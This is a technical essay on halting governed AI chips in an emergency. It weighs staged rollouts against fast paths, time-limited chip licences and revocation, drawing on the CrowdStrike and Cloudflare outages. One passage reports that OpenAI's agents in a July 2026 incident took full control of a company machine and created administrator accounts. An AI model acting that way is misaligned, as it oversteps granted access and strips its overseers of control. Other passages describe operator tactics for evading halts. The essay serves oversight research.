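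A patch is worth installing when its expected cost is no greater than the expected cost of a break-in. The patch's expected cost is the cost of installing it, plus the chance that it is bad multiplied by the cost of recovering from it. The expected cost of a break-in is the chance of one multiplied by the cost of recovering from it.

The risk from installing a faulty patch falls with time, because other people install it and report any faults, while the risk from leaving the flaw unpatched rises as tools for exploiting it spread.

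Beattie and colleagues estimated how often patches are bad by examining 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of security flaws. They had patches to assess for 112 of the entries, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. Half of the 20 faults came to light within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest took 500. Three of the replacement patches were faulty too.

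The researchers had much more trouble estimating the chance of a break-in, because many victims never report attacks and the number of vulnerable machines on the internet is huge and uncertain. They left each administrator to estimate the risk locally. For those who couldn't, they suggested patching after either 10 or 30 days, because new problems appeared noticeably less often after those points.

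If emergency orders were as unreliable as those patches, the break-even delay in the example would be 77 hours instead of 4.3. That is probably too pessimistic, since many of the revised patches would not have disabled a whole fleet. Shostack, one of the study's authors, notes in a mailing-list post, *Microsoft and Security*, that the team had not examined whether some vendors' faults were more severe than others'. But the patches came from vendors with established products, while an order drafted during an emergency might be the first of its kind.

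Administrators who wait 10 days before patching get their evidence from people who didn't wait. Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. An authority that updates a whole fleet cannot rely on others to go first, so it has to update a canary group before the rest. The study leaves out the option of switching off the vulnerable service, which is the closest equivalent of a halt order.

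### Where the formula can mislead

Nobody has a record of emergency orders to governed chips from which to estimate *p*, and *q* may rest on a single intelligence report. The formula is still useful because only the ratio of the two matters. In the example, a 41-hour rollout is worse than an immediate push whenever *q* is more than about 1.05 times *p*. The authority therefore has to judge whether the threat is more likely to be real than the order is to be faulty, which it can do without knowing either number precisely.

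Haste can worsen both numbers. Engineers will make more mistakes if they write a rule in an hour instead of a week, and officials who act on the first report will respond to more false alarms. Staging also gives officials time to learn that the threat isn't real and cancel the order, a benefit the formula omits. With *q* at 10%, nine out of ten orders would halt somebody who had done nothing wrong.

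The method works less well for catastrophic harms. Suppose a real threat has a one-in-10,000 chance each hour of causing $10 trillion of damage. Then *H* is $1 billion an hour, and with *q* at 10% the break-even delay is less than 16 seconds. Even if *q* were only one in 10,000, the break-even delay would be 4.3 hours, the same as in the original example. An alarm that is almost certainly false would then justify as much haste as the original example's alarm, which had a 10% chance of being real, only because someone had entered a very large value for *H*.

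An authority that skipped the canary stage for every such alarm would eventually break the fleet. If 1% of pushes are faulty, 100 untested pushes have a 63% chance of including at least one bad one. That failure could also be a catastrophe if essential services depended on the chips or if governments abandoned the whole scheme afterwards. An expected-cost formula can include these losses in *C*, but the figure would be as speculative as the one for *H*. One safeguard would be to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before anyone may skip the canary stage, however terrible the suspected harm.

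The formula also assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. Often it doesn't, and the authority should then replace *HT* with its best estimate of the total harm done by time *T*. Suppose a company is about to copy a dangerous model to a country outside the treaty and will finish in two hours. A one-hour rollout would stop the copying in time, but a three-hour rollout would be no better than a three-day one. The July attack did much of its damage to Hugging Face in the first 13 hours, so the second day of a delay would have added far less harm than the first. For a training run, the harm may be close to zero until the model reaches the dangerous level and then jump. In each case, knowing when the deadline falls is more useful to the authority than knowing the average harm per hour.

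So far, *C* has included only false halts, but a faulty order can also cause a missed halt. If the target's chips fail to act on the order but can still accept another, the authority can correct the order and send it again. Staging offers little protection against this kind of fault. An immediate push reveals it at once because the forbidden run continues, while a canary group reveals it only if some of its chips are doing work that the order should stop.

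A worse fault would leave the target's chips running and unable to accept any further order. The run could then continue until its licences expired. With three weeks left on them, the expected harm at $100,000 an hour would be about $50 million, slightly more than the cost of stopping the whole fleet for a day. If every faulty push did both kinds of damage, the break-even delay in the example would roughly double, from 4.3 hours to 8.9. The chance of a missed halt can therefore be a reason to test an order for longer, even when the order is meant to stop something quickly.

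## Fast paths for emergency instructions

An authority could keep the 41-hour rollout for ordinary rules, such as a change to the training limit, and send emergency halt orders by a fast path, a separate delivery route that shortens or skips the rollout's stages. The security company CrowdStrike had both a slow and a fast route in July 2024, when a single file sent by the fast one crashed millions of Windows computers.

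### Three ways to save time

The fast path could skip the stages and send the order to every chip at once, or it could shorten the stages, for instance to a single ten-minute wait after the canary group. It could also send the order straight to the suspect's chips and use the ordinary stages for the rest of the fleet, in case the suspect moves the work to other chips.

The table compares these options using the break-even example, in which an immediate push to a million chips loses an expected $480,000 to faults and each hour of delay costs $100,000. It also assumes that 40% of serious faults appear within ten minutes and that the suspect has 16,000 chips.

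| Route | Expected loss from faults | Expected loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages over 41 hours | $48,000 | $4,100,000 | $4,148,000 |
| No stages | $480,000 | $0 | $480,000 |
| One ten-minute canary stage | $288,000 | $17,000 | $305,000 |
| Suspect's chips at once, others over 41 hours | $55,000 | $0 | $55,000 |

The last row is correct only if the authority has identified the right chips. If the dangerous work is running somewhere else, it may continue for up to 41 hours, at an expected cost of $4.1 million. A 6% chance of that mistake is enough to make the ten-minute canary stage the better choice.

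Sending the order to the suspect's chips also can't test whether it would leave everyone else's chips running, because the suspect's chips are supposed to stop. The authority could test this by sending the order at the same time to a canary group of chips that should keep running.

### A new rule set every ten minutes

The AI alignment researcher David Dalrymple (2025) proposed in *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware should be able to do, that the authority should be able to update the rules "every 10 minutes maybe", partly to respond to an AI catastrophe. He also wanted owners to be able to trust that their chips would be restricted only under disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut them down.

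The updates would have to reach chips with no outgoing connection. Dalrymple suggests broadcasting the signed rule sets and passing them through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out. An operator could then isolate a dangerous model from the internet and still receive halt orders. But a chip behind a data diode can't confirm that an order has arrived or report a fault, so the authority would need canaries that can report back. These might differ from the isolated chips in hardware or workload.

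Suppose chips check for a new rule set every ten minutes. An order that is ready at a random moment waits five minutes on average for the next check, when the canary chips load it. If they stay healthy, the other chips load it ten minutes later, so the whole fleet has the order after 15 minutes on average and 20 at most. Loading the order, judging the results and sending it on take up part of the ten minutes between checks, so the test may last only about seven minutes.

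Seven minutes is long enough to catch a fault that crashes chips as soon as they load the order and, with enough canaries, one that strikes at random times. Ten thousand canaries provide about 1,170 chip-hours of testing in seven minutes, slightly more than 1,000 canaries provide in an hour. In such a short test, unrelated failures are also less likely to be mistaken for a faulty order. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 10,000 chips would have about a 3% chance of even one interruption in seven minutes. The release system could therefore cancel the rollout whenever two separate jobs stopped unexpectedly, and it would rarely cancel a sound order.

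Faults that appear after a fixed delay are harder to catch. No number of canaries will catch an error that takes 15 minutes to appear. Slow measurements don't help either. The error-rate limit in Brahmbhatt and colleagues' example uses a ten-minute window, so the first full reading would come too late.

The authority could catch more delayed faults by waiting several times during the rollout. If it kept the five stages of the 41-hour schedule but waited ten minutes between them, the last chips would receive the order 40 minutes after the first. A fault that took 15 minutes to appear would reach 10,000 chips, instead of the million it would reach with a single ten-minute wait. The extra half hour costs $50,000 in the example, which is worth paying if it prevents slightly more than a tenth of the expected damage from faults.

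### CrowdStrike's two routes

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the two routes the company used to update its sensor. CrowdStrike tested new sensor software automatically and manually, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The quicker route carried Rapid Response Content, files of configuration data, not code, that describe patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. A program called the Content Validator checked these files, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

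The fault entered through the slow route, in a version of the sensor that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. This version could use a new type of pattern, designed to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of the new type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Testing did not reveal the mismatch because every test pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April also accepted any value for that input.

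At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent two more patterns, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The Content Validator passed it because the validator, too, was written as if there would be 21 inputs. When Windows next notified the sensor of communication between programs, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after sending it.

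Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those affected ran critical services. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file. According to heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*, some administrators had to go to thousands of computers, which sometimes took days. About 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July. Fortune (2024) reported that the American airline Delta estimated its losses from cancelled flights at more than $500 million.

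Even a ten-minute canary stage would probably have contained the outage, because the crashes began almost at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 0.1% of the computers it eventually hit, about 8,500 of them would have crashed.

Staging the sensor software had not helped, because the faulty code did nothing until a file on the quick route used it. CrowdStrike had trusted the new patterns partly because the March test and earlier releases had gone well, but neither the test nor those releases had used the 21st input. An authority that stages its firmware carefully could make the same mistake if the first real halt order is also the first message to run the code that handles such orders.

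CrowdStrike added several protections. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it. When engineers build the software, a separate check compares the number of inputs defined with the number supplied. New tests try a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also now releases Rapid Response Content in stages.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. The sensor can detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode without human help. Customers can set separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or pin a machine to one version of the content. Pinning would be unsuitable for governed chips because an operator could use it to avoid a halt. If a chip recovered from repeated crashes by turning off its guarantee processor, an operator could also escape the rules by crashing the chip on purpose.

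### Limits on what the fast path can carry

The simplest limit is to ban new code from the fast path. This rules out errors in hastily written software, but the authority can then forbid only what the code already on the chips can detect. The limit would not have prevented CrowdStrike's outage, because the faulty file contained no code.

A stricter limit is to allow only a short, fixed list of instructions. There might be four: stop all work, stop training but allow inference, lower the limit on training computation, and lift an earlier order. The code for each would already be on the chip, as with a dormant rule. If the fleet had five chip models and six firmware versions, there would be 120 combinations of instruction, model and version, few enough for engineers to test them all before any emergency. The drawback is that none of the four instructions may suit an unforeseen emergency.

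The tests should also cover every kind of work that an instruction might interrupt. Cloudflare has a killswitch for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule in its security software, and had used it several times before 5 December 2025. That day, its engineers followed their standard procedure but used the killswitch for the first time on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the further set, but the software failed when it then tried to read the missing results. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications that rely on Cloudflare's network.

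Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends killswitches because every system eventually behaves unexpectedly, and engineers then need as many ways as possible to change its behaviour. This is a persuasive argument for more controls when a company is repairing its own service. On a governed chip, there is more to be said for a short list, because each extra control is also another power that someone could misuse.

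Bounds on values protect against typing errors. Suppose the authority wants to lower the training limit from 10^26 operations to 10^25 but enters 10^15, which a modern AI chip can reach within seconds. A guarantee processor that accepts only values between 10^24 and 10^26 would reject the message. It would not catch a wrong value inside that range, and it would prevent the authority from quickly setting a limit below 10^24 if a model trained with 10^23 operations turned out to be dangerous.

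The chip should check the format of each message itself, including its length and the number of fields, before acting on it. CrowdStrike's validator ran on the company's servers and was built on a false assumption about the sensor, which had no check of its own. However, a chip with old firmware may reject a valid order in a newer format and fail to halt. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the format the same for years, but they would have to leave out useful additions.

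Some messages will be unreadable, and designers have to decide in advance how a chip responds. It should ignore a message with invalid signatures, because otherwise anyone could stop it by sending nonsense. If the signatures are valid but the contents make no sense, the authority has probably made a mistake and can send a correction ten minutes later. Stopping a million chips for those ten minutes would cost $333,000 in rent. Ignoring the message would prolong the threat by ten minutes, which has an expected cost of $17,000 in the example. Stopping would be cheaper only if the expected harm were above $2 million an hour.

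A chip could also fall back on a restrictive baseline rule set. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a baseline that would always allow computation in small clusters with limited connections, and perhaps some workloads that authorities had already approved. This would make a false halt less disruptive, but it would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

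An order could also expire automatically, for example after 24 hours, unless the authority renewed it. Expiry limits the harm from a false halt even if the authority can no longer reach the chip to correct it. It would not restore a chip whose guarantee processor had crashed, because the processor would no longer be tracking the deadline. A dishonest operator could also escape the halt by blocking the renewal and waiting for the order to expire.

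None of these limits would be dependable if officials could remove them with an update during a crisis. Dalrymple wants some updates to restrict future policies irreversibly, and an authority could use such an update to permanently limit what the fast path may carry. Petrie and Aarne warn that under permanent restrictions of this kind, nobody can patch a security flaw in the protected part of the system without the users' cooperation.

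### How routine changes end up on the fast path

CrowdStrike released the 19 July file as part of its regular operations, not in response to an emergency. The file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Cloudflare's engineers had more reason to hurry on 5 December, because they were protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. But the change that caused the outage was minor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* recounts that the fix had caused an error in an internal testing tool, so the engineers turned the tool off everywhere at once.

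Each use of a fast path is easy to justify on its own. It saves hours or days, and each push that goes well makes the next one seem safer. Officials have another reason to prefer the fast path if it also needs fewer signatures. After its two outages, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

An authority could detect the drift by requiring the sender to state in writing, for each use of the fast path, what harm the ordinary stages would have allowed. If the sender cannot name any, the message should have gone through the stages. Frequent use is another warning sign. An authority that sends one halt order and 30 "urgent" settings changes in a year has largely abandoned staged rollout.

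The chips could also limit how often the fast path is used. A guarantee processor might accept four fast-path messages a year and require a larger quorum to sign any more. Orders to lift a halt should not count towards the four. The quota might run out just before a real emergency, so the larger quorum would have to be available at short notice. Automatic expiry also discourages routine use, because permanent changes have to go through staged rollout anyway.

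However, if the authority almost never uses the fast path, staff may forget the procedure and faults may go unnoticed. Cloudflare has "break glass" procedures that give certain employees extra access in an emergency, but they were too slow in both outages. The company revised them and planned more frequent training exercises. When it finished the work in 2026, it said it had also introduced measures to keep its practices from lapsing. A chip authority could hold similar drills by sending a harmless test message to a canary group over the fast path.

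### Telling the operator to stop

The authority could telephone the data centre and tell the staff to stop the job or cut the power, so it may not need to send the chips anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two forms of emergency shutdown.

The first is to disconnect the whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders could verify this from the site's power draw and knowledge of any generators there, and possibly with thermal imaging. But this would also shut down any other important computing at the site, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing such computing with AI chips.

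The second option is to unplug only the AI chips or their servers. Cameras or inspectors could confirm that the chips were off. The operator could make this obvious by taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table, because AI chips need special racks, cooling and network equipment to run.

Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to data-centre controls, in which they include killswitches for chips. They put controls built into the chips in their lowest category of readiness. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes both kinds of control. It lists remote deactivation as a possible method. If the available methods cannot show that chips are not doing prohibited work, operators must power them off, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off.

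A telephone call is also less risky than pushing an order directly to the chips. If the authority gives one operator a confused instruction, the operator can ask what it means, and the mistake cannot disable chips in other countries. If the operator is willing and has staff on duty, a call is probably the best way to halt a single data centre.

Enforcement on the chip is more useful when the operator has lost control of its own systems. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents took full control of one of the company's machines and created administrator accounts. A guarantee processor separate from those machines could have blocked the agents' work even if staff had been locked out. It could also give an authority signed evidence that chips had stopped at sites inspectors were not allowed to enter.

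The main reason to build enforcement into chips is that some operators will refuse to stop. A fast path helps against an operator who stalls or lies but leaves the connection open. However fast the path is, a determined operator can block the message. In that case, only a chip that needs a licence to keep running would stop.

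## Stopping chips by letting their licences expire

A licensed chip stops when its licence expires, whether the authority has refused to renew it or the licensing service has broken down. The length of the licence therefore determines both how quickly a deliberate halt takes effect and how long the chips can keep running during an outage.

### How chips would count and receive licences

Two reports proposed such licences for AI chips in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a security module that blocks the chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a key. A team at the research organisation RAND called its version offline licensing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that Yonadav Shavit had made a similar proposal in 2023. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap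 and colleagues (2025) point to a commercial precedent, Intel's On Demand scheme, which remotely activates extra features on its Xeon processors.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal design. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough for about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip handles it as follows:

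1. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the signature, the chip's identity and the serial number, which must be higher than any it has already used.
3. It permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and sets its meter to the new allowance.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

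Petrie and Aarne would let the guarantee processor track a licence's expiry with either a cycle counter or a secure clock. If the chip counts cycles, an operator can switch it off and save its allowance for later, which would delay a halt. A chip that collected a day's allowance every day for 90 days without using any of it could run for 90 days after the authority stopped issuing licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to prevent this. With a secure clock, licences expire even if unused, but the clock has to keep accurate time while the chip is switched off.

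Chips with no internet connection can receive licences by any other route. The owner could email a list of chips to the regulator and carry the licences in on a storage device. For frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest a one-way data diode.

One-way delivery works only if the chip can record which licences it has used. Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept a new licence only every 18 days over a five-year life, so a halt could take weeks.

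A later design removes this limit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block generates a random number for every renewal and accepts only a licence made for that number. These numbers, about 10 kilobytes per chip at each renewal, have to leave the data centre. A cluster of 16,000 chips that renewed every five minutes would send out 46 gigabytes a day. An operator trying to keep a model from leaking might well object, since stolen data can be disguised as random numbers.

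No current AI chip has time-limited licences, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that engineers cannot add them to chips that lack certain firmware. In 2024, Petrie was more hopeful about Nvidia's H100 because its documentation implied that the chip had the necessary security features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that the H100 already counts its operations but would need extra logic to enforce a licence's limit.

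### Halt delay and outage tolerance

Suppose each licence is valid for a time *V* and each chip renews its licence every *r*, where *r* is shorter than *V*. If a chip last renewed its licence a time *t* before the authority decides to refuse further renewals, the chip runs for another *V* − *t* after the decision. The decision can come at any point between two renewals, so *t* lies between 0 and *r*, and the chip stops between *V* − *r* and *V* after the decision.

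The same calculation applies if the licensing service fails. The first chips to stop are those that were just about to renew, and they stop after *V* − *r*, so a shorter outage stops no chips.

If chips renew halfway through each licence, so that *r* = *V*/2, the results are:

| Licence valid for | Time from refusal to halt | Longest outage that stops no chip | Renewals a day for a million chips |
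|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 million |
| 24 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 million |
| 90 days | 45 to 90 days | 45 days | 22,000 |

Since *V* − *r* is always less than *V*, the longest outage a fleet can tolerate is always shorter than its worst-case halt delay. An authority that wants every chip to stop within an hour of a refusal must accept that an outage of less than an hour can stop some chips by accident.

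More frequent renewal narrows the gap between the longest outage chips can survive and the slowest halt. If chips renewed 24-hour licences every hour, they could survive a 23-hour outage, and the slowest halt would still take 24 hours. The average halt would lengthen from 18 hours to 23.5, though, because most chips would have a nearly new licence when the refusal came.

Twenty-four-hour licences would have lasted through Cloudflare's three-hour outage in November 2025 and Google's longer one that June, whereas ten-minute licences would have expired and stopped the whole fleet both times. In the break-even example, where each hour of delay costs an expected $100,000, ten-minute licences would save about $1.8 million per emergency compared with 24-hour ones. But a single three-hour outage of the licensing service would idle a million chips for most of that time, wasting about $5.8 million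 in rent. The shorter licences would be worthwhile only if emergencies were more than three times as common as outages of that length.

The formula assumes the chips stay switched on. In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance, so it needs a new licence before it can work again. A data centre that had a power cut during a licensing outage could not restart its chips, even if they had held 90-day licences. Operators could keep spare licences on the chips, as Petrie's earlier design allows, but every spare delays a halt. With one spare 24-hour licence, a chip could run for 48 hours after a refusal.

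### Why renewal dates should be spread out

Suppose a million chips have 24-hour licences that they renew every 12 hours, with the renewal times spread evenly over the day. At noon, a clerk's error puts the whole fleet on the list of chips to refuse. About 83,000 chips fail to renew in the first hour, but none stops before midnight. From then on, about 83,000 chips stop each hour until noon the next day.

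The authority therefore has two chances to notice the error. An alarm that counts refused renewals could detect it within minutes, 12 hours before it does any damage. If nobody sees the alarm, the first chips to stop after midnight act as a canary group. If the authority corrects the list by 1 a.m., about 8% of the fleet will have stopped.

If all the chips renewed their licences at the same moment, they would also stop at the same moment. Missed renewals would still give a warning, but no small group would stop first and reveal a mistake that the alarm hadn't detected.

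Renewal times can also bunch together by accident. After a six-hour outage of the licensing service, half the fleet would renew as soon as the service returned. That could overload the service, as restarting programs overloaded a Google database in June 2025. It would also leave half a million chips with licences that expire together. The authority could spread out the expiry times again by slightly varying the length of the next licences.

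Evenly spaced expiry times are awkward within a single training run, because the run is interrupted whenever one of its chips stops. If the licences of the 16,000 chips in a refused run expired at even intervals, one chip would stop every 2.7 seconds after the first 12 hours. An operator who knew the expiry times could keep restarting the run on the chips with the most time left, and get up to the equivalent of 18 hours' work from the whole cluster after the refusal. It would be simpler to give every chip in a cluster the same renewal time and vary the times between clusters. Each run would then stop all at once, but the fleet would still stop gradually.

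Gradual expiry also gives a guilty operator advance warning, as a staged rollout does. The operator's first refused renewal comes at least 12 hours before any of its chips stop.

### When a licence requires a new version

The minimum version number in each licence forces operators to install updates. CNAS wants this so that users must fix known security flaws. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that, without forced updates, a state could delay a new rule on its own chips until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break it.

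The same requirement can force a faulty update onto every chip. Suppose version 8 of the rules has an undiscovered fault, and at noon on Monday the authority starts issuing 24-hour licences that require version 8. A chip with version 7 can finish its current licence but cannot use the next one. By noon on Tuesday, every chip has either installed version 8 or stopped. The 41-hour rollout would have reached only half the fleet by then, so the licence deadline has overridden its last stage.

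An operator who spots the fault on Monday evening has no good option, because the chips will stop on Tuesday unless they get the update, which may make them fail. The authority can keep chips that still have version 7 running by issuing licences with the old minimum version. Rollback protection prevents chips that have already updated from going back, so they have to wait for version 9.

The authority can avoid this by raising the minimum only after the staged rollout has finished. With 24-hour licences, the last operators would then have to install the new version within 65 hours of the start of the rollout. With 90-day licences, they could delay for almost 92 days. Since each licence names a particular chip, the authority could also raise the minimum for a few chips at a time.

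Faults in the code that reads licences need a special test, because they appear only when a chip renews. Of 1,000 canaries with 24-hour licences, about 83 would renew in the first hour and reveal the fault. With 90-day licences, only about one would renew each hour, and a one-hour observation period would have a 40% chance of including no renewals. Engineers could avoid this by making every canary renew immediately after the update.

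### Grace periods, extra issuers and slower chips

A grace period lets a chip keep running for a while after its licence expires. This does not improve the trade-off, because a 24-hour licence with six hours' grace is equivalent to a 30-hour licence. A short grace period is still useful if the chip can use it only to save a checkpoint and finish users' requests, since an accidental halt would then do less damage.

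Alternatively, officials could sign an extension after confirming that an outage was genuine. *International Security Applications* considers a similar option for cases where governments cannot agree on the next update in time. But if one government's signature were enough, that government could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might accept a licence from any one of several governments, or might need signatures from all of them. If any of five governments can license a chip, an accidental halt requires all five services to fail, but a single government can keep a forbidden run going. If all five must sign, any of them can halt the run, but a failure at any of them can also stop the fleet. If three of the five must sign, a deliberate halt takes three refusals and an accidental one takes three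 failures.

A single authority can make its service more reliable by running copies of it in several places, without sharing control. Petrie also recommends delivering licences by satellite or on storage devices as a backup, and making licences last for days so that there is time to arrange this. The signing keys need backups too, because if the authority lost every copy, no chip could ever get another licence. Running copies of the service does not protect against a mistake in the refusal list that they all share.

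Al Ramiah and colleagues mention severely slowing a chip whose licence has expired, instead of shutting it down. If unlicensed chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed, an accidental halt would leave essential services with some capacity. A forbidden run would also continue, but its last three weeks of work would take 30 weeks. Petrie and Aarne point out that the right speed is hard to choose, because a high speed weakens the halt and a low one is little better than a shutdown.

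Restricting training and leaving inference alone would help more. A baseline rule set could do this by allowing models that governments had already approved. Many chips used only for inference might then never need a licence, and a licensing outage would not affect them. But a model's dangers may emerge only long after its release, when nobody can withdraw the approval.

### Cancelling a licence early

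The authority could also send a signed revocation message that cancels a licence before it expires. This would stop a chip within minutes unless the operator blocked the message, in which case the chip would run until its licence expired. Revocation therefore shortens the typical delay before a chip stops, but not the maximum delay. A revocation sent to the wrong chips would take effect just as quickly, without the warning that missed renewals provide. Recovery should be fairly easy as long as the chips can still accept a new licence.

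Designers could require each chip to confirm regularly that nobody has revoked its licence, and to stop if it gets no answer. But each confirmation would then in effect be a short-term licence, and an outage of the confirmation service would stop the fleet.

Websites have faced the same problem with certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check that a site is genuine. If someone steals a site's private key, the issuer can revoke its certificate. But for years, most browsers that checked for revocation accepted the certificate if they got no answer, because otherwise a failure at the issuer would have made its customers' sites unreachable. So an attacker who controlled the connection could block the check, much as a chip's owner could block a revocation message.

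The industry has responded partly by shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum for public websites fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days and rely on expiry instead of revocation. Its standard certificates last 90 days, and it has long advised sites to renew them after 60, which leaves 30 days to fix a failed renewal.

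Experience with web certificates suggests that automatic renewal can work on a very large scale with licences that last for days. It is weaker evidence for ten-minute licences, which would leave almost no time to repair a fault. Also, an expired certificate makes browsers show a warning but leaves the server running, while an expired licence stops the chip.

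## Halting only the chips that matter

A training run on 16,000 chips uses 1.6% of the illustrative fleet of a million. If the halt order covers only those chips, a mistake in it should not affect anyone else's. The authority has to decide which chips to include and whether to halt them, slow them down or bar them from new work.

### Five ways to select chips

The most precise order is a signed list of individual chips. Each guarantee processor looks for its own chip's identity on the list and ignores the order if it isn't there. At 16 bytes per chip, a list of 20,000 would take 320 kilobytes. Ordinary serial numbers would not be secure enough, because an operator might falsify them. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each chip a secret key, or deriving its identity from tiny physical variations between chips. They estimate this would take one to three years, though they have low confidence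 in most of their estimates.

Investigators are more likely to start with a company's name than a list of chips, so they need a register that links owners to chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up within a year. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a census based on chipmakers' records could cover nearly all data-centre AI chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of them. The last few chips would be hard to find because a government could press companies to falsify their records.

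Ownership is also an unreliable guide to which chips to halt. A company may train its models on rented chips, and an order against the cloud company that owns them would stop all its other customers too. The guarantee processor can't solve this problem because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, it can't verify who really benefits from a computation.

The authority needs to know where chips are to select them by site. Timing a signal between a chip and a trusted server usually shows only which country the chip is in, although a server very close to the chip can locate it much more precisely. Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible within two to four years. Barnett and colleagues, who include Scher, put hardware-based location tracking in their lowest category of readiness. The ratings are compatible because the first concerns what engineers could build with strong political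 support and the second concerns what they have built so far. For now, an authority would have to rely on shipping records and inspections, which Barnett and colleagues consider technically ready. The Chip Security Act would require records that could add to these.

An order could also cover a whole connected cluster. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the developer declares before a run which chips will exchange data. In one version, the guarantee processors request permission from an outside authority before they distribute encryption keys. The authority would then have an up-to-date record of every cluster and could halt a run by naming any one of its chips. In the other version, the processors look up one another's keys in a local table, and the authority learns nothing. The first version makes targeted halts much easier, but it requires every company to reveal how it arranges its chips.

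Selecting chips by workload size requires no register. An order could apply to any chip whose log shows more than 10^25 operations, and each guarantee processor can check this itself. A developer could evade the order by dividing a model into several specialised networks and training each on separate chips, so that no log shows the total. Petrie and colleagues expect that splitting a model into smaller parts would make it less capable, so a lower threshold could partly compensate.

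The type of workload is harder to establish. If a classifier mistakes 1% of permitted work for forbidden training, an order meant for 20,000 chips will also stop 9,800 of the other 980,000. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator can keep altering forbidden work until the classifier passes it. An honest developer may not want to reveal its real work to prove that a halt was a mistake. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead submit a harmless job that triggers the same error.

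An order can halt only chips that meet two conditions, such as being on the list and having logged more than 10^25 operations. A listed chip that its owner has since sold to a hospital would then probably keep running. But a guilty operator could keep a chip running by defeating just one of the tests.

In Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG, authorities would not need to know who owned each chip or where it was. Of the five methods, only selection by workload fits that idea. Petrie and colleagues think early versions will need a register of chips anyway, so that inspectors can find them and check for tampering.

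### What to do to the selected chips

The authority can choose from several measures, here in order of severity:

| Measure | Effect on a large training run | Effect on services in use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new jobs | Continues until it has to restart | Continue, but can't restart or expand |
| Slow chips to a tenth of normal speed | Takes ten times as long | Handle fewer requests, more slowly |
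| Restrict connections between groups of chips | Takes about 100 times as long | Text continues, but images and video may not |
| Save a checkpoint and stop | Stops within minutes and loses little work | Stop after finishing current requests |
| Stop at once | Loses all work since the last checkpoint | Stop in the middle of requests |

Refusing new jobs may also stop existing ones, if resuming after an interruption counts as a new job. A training run like the one for Meta's Llama 3, which had more than eight interruptions a day, would then probably stop within hours. A smaller run has fewer interruptions and might continue for days. Services would gradually lose capacity as servers failed and could not restart.

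Slowing chips to a tenth of their normal speed can disrupt a service more than a training run. The run still finishes eventually, but a service that normally uses half its capacity could handle only a fifth of its usual requests, and the rest would go unanswered.

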